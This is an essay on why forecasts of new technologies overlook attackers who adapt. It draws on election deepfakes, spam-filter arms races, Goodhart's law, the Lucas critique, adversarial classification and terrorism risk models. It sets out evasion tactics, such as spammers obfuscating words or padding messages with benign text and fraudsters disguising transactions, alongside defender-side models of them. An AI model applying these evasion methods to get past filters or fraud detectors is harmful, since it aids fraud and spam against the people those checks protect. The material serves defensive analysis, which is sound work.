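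In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For instance, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One of the best-known deepfakes was a robocall in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, but the caller could have hired an impersonator instead. *Cheap fakes*, which people make with ordinary editing or misleading captions, were also far more common than AI fakes. One project found seven times as many of them in the American election.

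Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making false content was never the hard part, since it still has to reach voters, and those who believe it mostly agree with it already. They note that similar warnings about AI in 2019, 2020 and 2023 were not followed by the expected flood. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise concludes that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes.

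The count of 78 may be too low, because the database includes only deepfakes that someone noticed and may have missed many others. Another list for the same year's elections has 133. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they were evaluating their own forecast. And counting deepfakes doesn't measure how many votes they changed, although nobody has produced good evidence that they changed many.

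People also disagree about why deceptive deepfakes were rare. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that political consultants, influencers and others often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It contrasts this with explanations, including Kapoor and Narayanan's, that stress cost and distribution. Better AI will change little if distribution is the obstacle. But if people are holding back to protect their reputations, deception could spread quickly once voters and courts stop punishing it, or among people who have no reputation to lose.

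In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* renewed the alarm ahead of the American midterm elections that November. The article reports that most state laws on political deepfakes require campaigns to disclose their use of AI but do not limit it. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the magazine that the technology moves so fast that legislators will be "addressing yesterday's problems".

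If the headline is right, anyone who concluded from 2024 that political deepfakes would stay rare was wrong within two years. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extra false content mostly competes for the attention of the same partisans, so a flood of deepfakes alone would not refute them. That would take evidence that deepfakes changed the minds of people who did not already agree with their message. An article written months before the vote can't provide that evidence, so the strongest warnings of 2024 remain unproven.

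### How common each error was

The best available count supports the claim that press forecasts of the early 1990s normally left attackers out, but not the claim that nobody saw them coming. Whether a forecast included attackers depended heavily on who made it. Denning, Bellovin and Cheswick worked on security, so attackers were their subject. Negroponte, who was far more widely quoted, said little about attackers in the predictions that Book and Frontani collected, apart from a remark that there would be no "bit police". Attackers appear often in the 30 later predictions that Williams and colleagues surveyed, including criminals who reuse hacking tools that leak from governments, but Williams and colleagues had searched specifically for predictions about security and privacy.

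Nobody has measured how often forecasts that named attackers were wrong, and the examples here are not a random sample. Among them, forecasters seldom invented a threat: spam, computer worms, attacks on power grids and political deepfakes were all real. They more often exaggerated the damage, as with spam, or expected it too early, as with the power grid. They also expected a single disaster when the harm came as thousands of small thefts. Many of the forecasts that look best in hindsight, including Denning's, gave no date or quantity, so they could hardly have been wrong.

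## Why attackers get left out

Most press forecasts of the early 1990s did not mention attackers. Bill Gates and the designers of PageRank did consider them but underestimated them, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover every case. People have proposed several explanations, but nobody seems to have tested them on a large sample of forecasts. The best check is to see which cases each one fits.

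### Engineers plan for faults

Engineers learn to ask what might break, how often, and what would happen as a result. In his 1975 memo on junk mail, Postel mainly asked what a broken computer would do, and computer makers at the time assumed any security violation was an accident. Someone who thinks this way will prepare for a flood of unwanted messages, but not for a sender who changes address to get around a block.

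Schneier wrote in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers study failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study "unintelligent failure modes", such as a flood under a building or lightning striking a power line, rather than failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan added that accidents are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse, so it can make sense to listen to the engineer first.

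Software testing shows why the two kinds of failure need different treatment. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a large operating system with a million bugs, each turning up once in a billion hours of use. Testers who put in 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000 of them. An attacker who puts in 1,000 hours will find one, and there is a 99% chance that the testers have missed it. (Anderson's figure is 90%, but that would take 100 million hours of testing.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find one that does, still a hundredth of the testers' effort.

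A bug that turns up once in a billion hours hardly matters to an ordinary user, but an attacker who finds it can use it against every copy of the program. So a forecaster who judges a program by how rarely it crashes will learn little about how easily someone could break into it.

This explanation doesn't fit the later cases, where the designers had attackers in mind. Dwork and Naor designed their email puzzles to stop people who sent junk mail, and PageRank's designers discussed sellers who wanted to manipulate rankings. But they misjudged how much attackers could spend or whose computers they would use.

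### Early users trust one another

Anyone who misbehaved on the early ARPANET risked their career for little gain, so few users had a reason to attack. A forecaster who saw only good behaviour could easily have attributed it to the users' character and expected it to continue after strangers joined.

Trust also makes it awkward to bring up attackers. One commenter on Schneier's essay pointed out that people look for places where they can let their guard down. Another complained that when they described how someone might abuse a system, listeners objected to the analysis instead of the poor security, with replies like "only a criminal would think like that".

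The ARPANET fits this explanation until about 1973, when high-school students got hold of a master password. Web search and online payments don't fit it, because their users were strangers from the start. Much of the evidence also comes from what the internet's designers said decades later, when they knew what had gone wrong.

### The reward for attacking arrives late

The invented payment app became worth attacking only once it had 50,000 users. Any trial with fewer users would have shown no attacks, however weak the app's checks were.

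The change can come suddenly. As Ross Anderson explains, each new user of a network makes it more useful to everyone else, so networks often grow slowly at first and then very fast. Credit cards took almost two decades to take off. A forecaster might therefore have many years of records without attacks before the network quickly becomes worth attacking.

The Storm botnet made one sale for every 12 million spam messages, so nobody could have run that business on the ARPANET, which had too few users. Criminals also mostly ignored Macs while few people owned one.

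The explanation works only for attackers who want a reward that grows with the number of users. It doesn't fit Robert Morris or the high-school students, who attacked small networks without earning anything. It doesn't fit PageRank either, because companies were already selling search manipulation when the paper came out. Forecasters can also estimate what an attack would be worth before any have happened. Eric Schmidt said in 1995 that a criminal on a network could attack a million people at once, and a forecaster could have estimated the value of such an attack then.

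### Data from before anyone had a reason to cheat

Even a forecaster with plenty of data can go wrong if people change their behaviour once someone starts using the data. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when central banks began trying to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Economists can measure money in several ways, depending on which kinds of bank deposit they count, and each country tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most steadily.

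By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

Goodhart meant this as a humorous aside and says it rested on limited observation. The oil shock and a property crash had disturbed the economy as well. The measure with the best past record also usually owes part of that record to luck, so some decline was likely anyway. But the remark became known as Goodhart's law, and in 1997 Marilyn Strathern put it more simply, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

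Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine patterns that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, rather than coincidences.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas explained more rigorously why such patterns break. Governments were comparing policies using economic models made of equations fitted to past behaviour, such as how much firms invest at a given tax rate. Lucas argued that these equations describe people's best decisions in the circumstances of the time. When a policy changes those circumstances, the best decisions change too, and the old equations no longer hold. This argument is now called the *Lucas critique*.

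One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm's capital costs 14% a year. Owning the machine for a year then costs $290. If the government introduces a 10% credit, the firm pays $900 for the machine.

- If the credit is permanent, next year's buyers can also get new machines for $900, so the used machine will be worth 85% of that, or $765. Owning it for the year costs $261, a saving of $29.
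- If the credit lasts only one year, the used machine will be worth $850. Owning it for the year costs $176, a saving of $114.

A temporary credit therefore gives firms a much stronger reason to buy now than a permanent one does. The standard method, which Lucas took from a study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, assumed that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But governments wanted to use the credit as a temporary measure during recessions.

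Firms that have seen such credits before will also invest less in years without one, because a new credit would reduce the value of what they already own. If the government offers no credit for five years on average and then offers one for a year, the effect on investment is about 4.5 times what the standard method predicts. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller in practice because firms take time to adjust.

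Lucas acknowledged that the models forecast the next few months well, partly because forecasters kept correcting the equations for recent errors. But that success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a spam filter that engineers update every week may work well without helping much to predict what spam will look like in two years.

Attackers make the problem harder because they gain when defenses fail, as a spammer does when a filter misses spam. A firm that claims a tax credit, by contrast, is doing what the government wants. Lucas proposed that governments follow rules the public understands, because people's responses are easier to predict when they and the forecaster expect the same policy. If a bank explained its fraud checks, it might predict criminals' responses more easily, but it would also help them get around the checks.

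### Spam as data that reacts

Around 2003, Tom Fawcett of Hewlett-Packard argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that researchers were studying spam in the wrong way. Most of them treated filtering as sorting a fixed collection of messages into spam and legitimate mail. Fawcett compared this with filtering a real mailbox. Spam's share ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% across researchers' collections, and in one person's mail the daily share varied between 32% and 90% within a month.

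The content of spam changed too, sometimes for reasons unrelated to filters. In April 2003, spammers sent a huge number of advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon faded, and the words that had identified it became nearly useless to filters.

Spammers made other changes to get around filters. When filters began searching for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", or broke up words with code that mail programs did not display. Some filters then removed the extra punctuation and code before analyzing the message, and counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also added ordinary English words to fool filters that classified messages by their words.

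A forecaster can allow for passing fashions by collecting data over a longer period. That doesn't work for spammers' reactions to a filter, because spammers have no reason to react until someone uses the filter. Fawcett wrote that data miners, who search large datasets for patterns, did not think of the source of their data as "an active entity that will react in turn". Li, citing 2004 work by Dalvi and colleagues, describes the same error: standard classifiers are built on the assumption that whatever produces the data is independent of the classifier.

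PageRank fits this explanation fairly well, because people had little reason to make links to influence a search engine until Google began ranking pages by them. But its designers had written that people seeking attention adapt to search engines, so they at least knew their data might change. Gates's promise to end spam doesn't fit, because it relied on new defences rather than a past pattern.

### Habits of mind

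Schneier once opened an ant farm with a friend and found a card for ordering the ants by mail. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. When he heard about a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

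Schneier calls this way of thinking the *security mindset* and says that it does not come naturally to most people, including engineers. In 2008, a student in a University of Washington course that tried to teach it wrote that a car dealership had returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name. Most customers would be glad it was so easy.

The evidence for the mindset is mostly anecdotes like these. A sceptical reader replied that police officers, intelligence analysts and accountants also look for weaknesses in their own fields. Another reader, Emmett Shear, who wrote software and looked after its security, said that trying to do both on the same day gave him a headache and never worked. If that is common, someone who has spent the day imagining how people will benefit from a technology will find it hard to imagine how they will abuse it.

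Different people also tend to do the two tasks, as they did among the forecasters of the early 1990s. Economists could have estimated what an attack would earn, but they came to the subject late. According to Anderson's *Security Economics*, the first workshop on the economics of information security took place in June 2002.

Nobody has measured how much this separation mattered, and bringing in specialists can cause the opposite error of overestimating attacks. From 2005 on, some security firms wrongly predicted a flood of Mac malware, even though they had plenty of practice at thinking like attackers.

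### Who gains and who pays

Companies may have good commercial reasons not to think about attackers early on. In markets where each user attracts others, the first product to become popular can keep its lead for years. Ross Anderson argues that this makes it rational to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security would also make work harder for outside programmers, whose software a new system needs to attract users.

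A company in that position has little reason to mention attackers when describing its product's future. It may also prefer not to look too closely for them later. In discussing Goodhart's law, Goodhart notes that authorities who set a target may ignore signs that people are manipulating it so they can claim success. A company that publishes figures on its own fraud or spam faces the same temptation. Firms that sell protection against attacks have the opposite incentive, which may help explain their early warnings about Macs.

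Anderson's main argument is that security tends to fail when the people who could provide it are not the ones who suffer without it. Cash machines are one example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and fraud eventually became widespread. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

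Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian on attacks that use thousands of hijacked computers to overwhelm a website. People might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but they are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon. Spammers benefited from the same indifference when they sent messages through strangers' PCs.

This directly explains why people fail to protect a system, but not why they fail to forecast attacks on it. A British bank could have predicted the fraud correctly and still decided to let its customers pay for it. But Anderson describes those banks as complacent, and people who don't expect to bear a loss have less reason to estimate it. The argument doesn't fit PageRank, whose designers had a strong reason to forecast correctly because a search engine full of junk loses users.

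### Was leaving attackers out a mistake?

Some designers left out protection because they valued openness more. In 2008 Clark, who had defended email's design, imagined a "Victorian" email system in which nobody could write to a stranger without an introduction. It would have kept out most spammers, but also people with a good reason to write to someone new. Clark also considered a separate network for shopping that would admit only people who gave a credit card number. If it proved safer and attracted other activities, people without cards would lose access to more and more of the internet.

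The benefits of openness may justify email's design, but they are a weaker justification for leaving spam out of a forecast. Someone can decide that openness is worth having despite spam and still predict that spam will follow. That prediction would have given mail providers more time to prepare.

Hindsight is a more serious objection. Roque, drawing on research for intelligence analysts, lists the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how foreseeable it was. Spam looks obvious now because it happened. In the early 2000s, worms that would infect most vulnerable machines within seconds also looked plausible, but they never came. Anyone who had predicted every attack that seemed about as likely as spam would often have been wrong.

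It is fairer to judge forecasters by what they could have known when they wrote. By that standard, Postel did well in 1975, since nobody yet had much to gain from sending junk mail on a small research network. PageRank's designers did worse, because they knew companies sold search manipulation and had figures for how fast searches were growing. Gates's forecast is the hardest to excuse, because a newspaper report on his speech mentioned that infected machines were already sending most spam.

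In other cases someone foresaw the attack, but nobody acted. Willis Ware warned about spies on computer networks in 1967, and a 1972 report for the US Air Force warned against repairing insecure systems one flaw at a time. In 2001 Ross Anderson wrote that the security community had known about the problem with such repairs ever since. One commenter on Schneier's essay had worked for a firm that controlled heating in public buildings. Anyone could phone the firm's computer, connect without a password and turn off the alarms on a school's boiler. The employee complained repeatedly, but the firm did nothing until the film *WarGames* showed teenagers breaking into a military computer.

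Roque borrows a distinction from a study of military defeats. An organisation *fails to learn* if it knows about a danger and does not respond properly, and it *fails to anticipate* if it overlooks a danger it could easily have predicted. The heating firm failed to learn. ARPA is harder to classify. The man who ran its network had helped to oversee Ware's later report on security, so the agency had the warning. But its director's team also wrongly forecast that the Russians would need decades to learn how to break in.

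People who dismiss a warning often rely on their own forecast, and better forecasting would help in those cases. It would not help when an organisation believes the warning but finds it cheaper to do nothing. Making the organisation pay for the damage, as the law did with American banks, would probably do more.

### Which causes apply to AI

AI developers such as Google now plan for people who misuse their models, so they are less likely than early computer makers to treat every failure as an accident. They also employ security specialists. Forecasters elsewhere may still overlook attackers, especially when they write about AI's business benefits rather than its dangers.

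Trust among early users should hardly matter for a model that a company releases to the public, because strangers can use it from the first day. That trust could still mislead a company that tests a model only with its own staff and a few chosen customers.

The delay before attacks pay off is much shorter when a system reaches mass use within months. Suppose the payment app starts with 10,000 users and becomes worth attacking at 50,000. If its users double every year, it will go more than two years without fraud, but if they double every month, it will go only about ten weeks. Few forecasters would draw firm conclusions from ten weeks of data, so the delay should mislead them less than it used to.

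But the delay can return with each new use of a model. Hundreds of millions of people might use an AI assistant to answer questions while only a few thousand let it make payments. If nobody stole from those few thousand, that would be weak evidence of what will happen when millions let it make payments.

Old data remains a serious problem. A developer's record of misuse reflects the safeguards, prices and models of the time, all of which can change within months. Attackers can change tactics even faster. The Chinese campaign that promoted a bicycle brand to AI assistants relied on ranked lists for months, then mostly dropped them within days. Rapid adoption makes the problem worse because forecasters have less time to collect new data before the old data stops being useful.

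Commercial incentives have probably changed least. Developers still gain from releasing a product early, and the victim of a fraudulent email is usually not a customer of the company whose AI model wrote it. Unless the law or bad publicity makes the company bear some of the losses, it has less reason than the victim to find out how common such fraud will become. A forecaster who relies on a developer's estimate of misuse should therefore check whether that developer would bear any of the losses.

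## Calculating how an attacker responds to a defence

An adaptive forecast needs more than the past success rate of attacks. The forecaster lists what attackers could do once a defence is in place, calculates what they would gain from each option, and assumes they pick the best one, which may be to give up.

Suppose a bank faces 1,000 fraud attempts a day and installs a detector that catches 95% of them. The static forecast is 50 successful frauds a day. A success is worth $100 to a fraudster, and an attempt costs $2, including the risk of punishment. A fraudster who changes nothing will therefore make 0.05 × $100 − $2 = $3 per attempt on average, so fraud is still profitable.

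But fraudsters can also disguise an attempt, perhaps by shopping at the hours when the victim usually shops. The disguise costs another $10 and cuts the detection rate to 60%. A disguised attempt earns 0.4 × $100 − $12, or $28. Once fraudsters notice the difference, they will all switch, and 400 attempts a day will succeed, eight times the forecast. If the higher profit then attracts another 500 attempts a day, 600 will succeed.

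The disguise raises expected takings from $5 to $40, so it isn't worth using if it costs more than $35. If a success is worth only $10, every kind of attempt loses money, so nobody attacks.

| Value of a success | Cost of the disguise | Profit, plain attempt | Profit, disguised attempt | Successes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $3 | $28 | 400 |
| $100 | $40 | $3 | −$2 | 50 |
| $10 | $10 | −$1.50 | −$8 | 0 |

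As long as the disguise costs $10, the static forecast of 50 is wrong whatever a success is worth. If a success is worth less than $30, neither plain nor disguised attempts pay, so the correct forecast is 0. If it is worth more than $30, disguised attempts pay, and they always pay better than plain ones, so the correct forecast is 400.

The calculation also changes what the bank should buy. Raising the detection rate for plain attempts from 95% to 99% would achieve nothing, because nobody makes plain attempts any more, even though it would look good in a test on last year's fraud. Catching 90% of disguised attempts would send the fraudsters back to plain ones and bring successes down to 50. To drive them away altogether, the bank would have to catch more than 98% of plain attempts and more than 88% of disguised ones.

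*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-assisted hacking, where extra defence can at first make it more worthwhile for attackers to adapt.

### Adversarial classification

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm for spam filters. It described filtering as a game between a classifier, which sorts messages, and an adversary, who alters spam to get it through.

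The starting point was a naive Bayes filter, the standard method at the time. It gives each word a score according to how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero and an advertisement scores 5. If "linguistics" scores −3 and "conference" scores −2.5, a spammer who adds both words brings the total down to −0.5, and the advertisement gets through.

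The game then has three moves:

1. The filter learns its scores from mail that nobody has altered to fool it.
2. For each spam message the filter would block, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through. The spammer makes those changes if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.
3. The designer of a new filter builds the spammer's calculation into it. When a message arrives, the new filter finds the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up how common they are. It uses that total to judge whether the message is disguised spam.

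Dalvi and colleagues tried this on mail sent to a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged. The spammer gained 20 units for each delivered message and lost one for each added word, so he could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. That was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter.

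| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Add words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter also blocked slightly fewer legitimate messages. Spammers normally disguise their messages when they can, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate than it seems.

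These numbers are impressive, but the rules of the game favour the filter. Each side knows the other's costs and gains exactly. The spammer also believes that the old filter is still running, so the figure of 93 comes from a filter that has adapted to the spammer before the spammer has adapted to it. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the results never settled. The game also leaves out the case where nobody attacks, because a spammer who finds a disguise too costly sends the message undisguised instead of giving up.

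Later researchers mostly examined the assumption of shared knowledge. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a filter perfectly. They studied how attackers could learn enough about a filter to get past it, and found efficient ways to do so for filters that add up scores. A spammer who starts out knowing little about such a filter may therefore soon learn enough to evade it.

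*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) drops the assumption that the filter knows the spammer's exact gains, costs and beliefs. Its filter uses a range of possible values for each. The paper tested the filter on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, and let the spammer add one word to each spam message. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, on the same data, adding one word raises the share of spam that an ordinary filter misses from 19% to 50%. The 2018 paper's filter stayed above 90% accuracy under this attack, which was better than the ordinary filter's accuracy on unaltered mail.

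The method can take a lot of computation, though. If spammers could add or remove any of the 54 words, each message would have 2⁵⁴ possible versions, or about 18 quadrillion. Naveiro and colleagues kept the problem manageable by limiting the number of added words. The method also covers only the tricks that its designer thought to include. By 2004, for example, spammers were already replacing text with pictures, which a calculation about words would not have predicted.

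### The dispute over fixed attack probabilities

Terrorism analysts have argued about the same problem. In 2006 the American government completed a computer-based assessment of the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. It used an *event tree*, which divides an attack into stages and gives each possible outcome of a stage a probability. Engineers use event trees to study accidents at nuclear reactors, but some stages in this one were decisions by terrorists, and experts supplied the probabilities for those as well.

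A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected that the experts' probabilities were based on the past, whereas terrorists watch US defences and look for weaknesses. The committee said the chance that an adversary chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". One alternative it proposed has three steps: the government invests in defences, the terrorists see them and choose an attack, and the government responds with whatever its investments have made available.

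The committee advised against basing any decision on the assessment until its faults were corrected. Some faults were unrelated to attackers, such as mathematical mistakes and an infection model that needed data nobody had. The Department of Homeland Security, which had produced the assessment, promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, but the department itself would judge which ones qualified.

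In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities. They agreed that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt, and included game theory among the tools that might help. But they argued that every probability depends on what we know at the time, whether it concerns terrorism or an engineered system. They considered expected damage a useful first indicator of risk, and calculated it by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it would do.

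There are good practical reasons to have experts estimate the probability of an attack. An expert who thinks terrorists will avoid a well-guarded port can give an attack there a low probability, and raise it if the guards leave. A government with a limited budget has to compare threats somehow. A model of the terrorists' choices also needs inputs that nobody can observe, such as how much they value one target over another.

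Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a forecast can change the attack it describes. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attackers learn the ranking. If they choose the third attack because they expect the top two to be well defended, their knowledge of the ranking has made it wrong. If they instead trust the experts and choose the attack ranked most likely to succeed, the ranking will come true, but so would a random ranking if the attackers trusted it.

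Secrecy would deal with both of those cases, but Brown and Cox's next example works even if the attackers never see the forecast. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either plan kills a million people if it succeeds. The government has the resources to cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's better choice, so it seems the government should spend everything on defending against B.

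But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B would work. The attacker then uses B if it would work and tries A if it wouldn't, which is 40% of the time. In this case, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The table gives the average number of deaths using Brown and Cox's figures, including a case where the attacker can check both plans and prefers A if both would work.

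| Government's choice | Attacker can't check | Attacker can check B | Attacker can check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Defend against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

When the government doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the least bad worst case, which here is splitting the budget. If the attacker couldn't in fact check anything, splitting the budget leads to an extra 60,000 deaths on average.

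They also say that the risk is lowest when the attacker can check both plans, because some attacks then never happen. But by their own numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72% in that case. An attack becomes less likely (72% instead of certain), but every attack that happens succeeds.

The example is a strong argument against asking experts for a probability and stopping there, but a weaker one against using probabilities at all. An expert who knew that the attacker could check B would put the chance of B at 60% and of A at 40%, and the multiplication would then give the right answer. But to get those figures, the expert would have to work through the attacker's choices, which is what the National Research Council had asked for.

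Past data can mislead the expert too. In another invented case from Brown and Cox, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B, so the government strengthens its defences against A. What it doesn't know is that skilled attackers carried out most of the A attacks and hardly any of the B attacks:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
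| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do better with attack B. By making attack A harder, the government pushes them towards B, and their success rate roughly doubles.

Brown and Cox also cite research by Philip Tetlock, which they summarize as finding that experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. If that is right, it counts against their opponents, but also against any model that relies on experts to say what terrorists want. Brown and Cox would rather spend the money on making power grids and similar systems recover quickly from an attack, regardless of who carries it out or how.

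### Putting probabilities on the attacker's reasoning

In 2009, Ríos Insua, Rios and Banks proposed *adversarial risk analysis* as a compromise between conventional risk analysis and game theory. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as an answer to a shortcoming in each. Conventional risk analysis can't represent an attacker's strategic thinking. Game theory can, but it usually assumes that each side knows what the other wants, and knows that the other knows it. That assumption doesn't fit criminals and terrorists, who don't disclose this information.

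The method takes the defender's side and treats everything unknown about the attacker as a matter of probability. In the detector example, suppose the bank doesn't know what the disguise costs and thinks any figure from $5 to $45 is equally likely. An analyst would:

1. Draw a cost at random from that range.
2. Work out what a fraudster with that cost would do.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each choice comes out best.

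The disguise costs less than $35 in about three quarters of the draws, so the bank should put the chance that fraudsters use it at 75%. The average forecast is 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 50, or about 310 successes a day. This average is a sensible forecast if the cost is uncertain because it varies from one fraudster to another. If they all buy the same disguise from the same supplier, the real number will be either 400 or 50, and the bank should prepare for both.

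A full analysis would also draw the value of a success, what the fraudster believes about the detector, and how the fraudster thinks. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an analyst who considers three kinds of opponent equally likely: one who plays exactly as game theory prescribes, one who doesn't think strategically at all, and one who assumes that the defender doesn't. The chain of "I think that they think that I think" could in principle go on for ever, but studies suggest that people rarely go beyond two steps, except in highly structured games such as chess.

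This gives Ezell and colleagues the probability they wanted by analysing the attacker's choices, as their critics wanted. The analyst still has to guess what attackers want and what things cost them, but no longer has to guess how often they will attack. Attackers' wants and costs are usually better things to guess because they are less likely to change when the defence does. For example, the bank's detector changed how often fraud succeeds, but not what a fraudster can buy with $100. Lucas had a similar reason for modelling firms' decisions instead of extrapolating from their past investment.

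The method adds less to game theory than it may seem to. Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defence before choosing, the method gives the same answer as a standard kind of game in which the defender is unsure what type of attacker they face. In that case, it mainly adds a procedure for filling in the probabilities. They also concede that every version of the method takes "significant effort".

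One criticism of game theory is that it assumes opponents will do the most damaging thing possible, which leads to expensive defences. Brown and Cox's rule of preparing for the worst case has the same drawback. The expense seems reasonable when a mistake could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but a bank that treated card fraud the same way would probably spend more on prevention than it saved.

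### Testing the guesses

The forecast can still be roughly right if a fair number of attackers don't maximise their profit. Some fraudsters will never hear about the disguise, and others will stick with what they know. If a fifth of them keep making plain attempts, 330 attempts a day will still succeed, which is much closer to 400 than to 50.

Errors in the payoffs distort the forecast more. When a success is worth about $30, a difference of a dollar or two can change the forecast from 0 to 400. Costs vary between real fraudsters, so the forecast would change more gradually, but it would still be sensitive to small errors. For attackers who want revenge or attention, any estimate of what a success is worth may be little more than a guess.

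Analysts therefore vary each guess until the answer changes. Often they don't need a precise figure. The bank only has to find out whether the disguise costs more or less than $35, so if every fraudster it can learn about pays between $5 and $15, it can stop looking. Brown and Cox make the same point about their two plans. If further research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B in every case, so the research wouldn't help either side. Adam O'Donnell's forecast about Mac malware would have done badly in this test because it depended heavily on one guess about antivirus software.

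Another test is to build a defence on one set of guesses about attackers and then attack it with opponents who don't fit them. Naveiro and colleagues did this with the input they found hardest to estimate, the spammer's own belief about whether a message will be blocked. They compared their filter, which allowed for uncertainty about that belief, with one that was built as if the guess were certain. The two did about equally well when the guess was nearly right, but their filter did better when it was far off, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. Allowing for too much uncertainty, however, made the filter less accurate against spammers who behaved as expected.

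Those spammers were simulated, and they differed from the designers' guesses in only one belief. Real attackers can also do something the forecaster hasn't listed, so it is better to check the guesses against what attackers actually do. Banks and colleagues describe a simple way to combine a guess with observations. If the bank expects 70% of attempts to be disguised and gives that guess the weight of ten observations, it starts with a count of seven disguised and three plain. If 19 of the next 20 attempts are disguised, the estimate becomes 26 out of 30, or 87%.

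This rule works only while the detector stays the same. If the bank changes it, the count has to start again.

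## Forecasting an arms race over several rounds

Each time the bank changes its detector, fraudsters choose their methods again, and the bank then responds. After a few rounds there are too many possible paths to list. A forecaster can still try to predict something less detailed, such as the attackers' next move, the direction or speed of change in their methods, or which side will tend to gain.

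Attackers' goals are probably the easiest part to forecast. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what attackers want. But the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates it highly likely that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale.

### Spam drifted towards ordinary mail

Theoretical results on whether arms races are predictable are mixed. In some repeated games, players' strategies become chaotic, while in others they settle into regular patterns. Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) used spam as a test case in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*. They collected about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006, some from a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam.

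They counted how often each of more than 250,000 words and other features appeared in each message, then used a standard statistical method to condense these counts into 20 numbers per message. For every quarter from January 2001 to July 2003, they averaged each number separately for spam and legitimate mail. They then checked whether spam came to resemble legitimate mail, and whether it did so steadily.

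On the one number the paper plots, legitimate mail hardly changed over the ten quarters, while spam moved towards it with almost no reversals. The paper reports that the other 19 numbers behaved the same way and that other periods looked very similar.

So the direction was predictable even though individual campaigns weren't. Someone who had noticed this trend in early 2003 could have expected spam to look more like ordinary mail by the summer. They could not have foreseen the flood of advertisements for Iraq playing cards that April.

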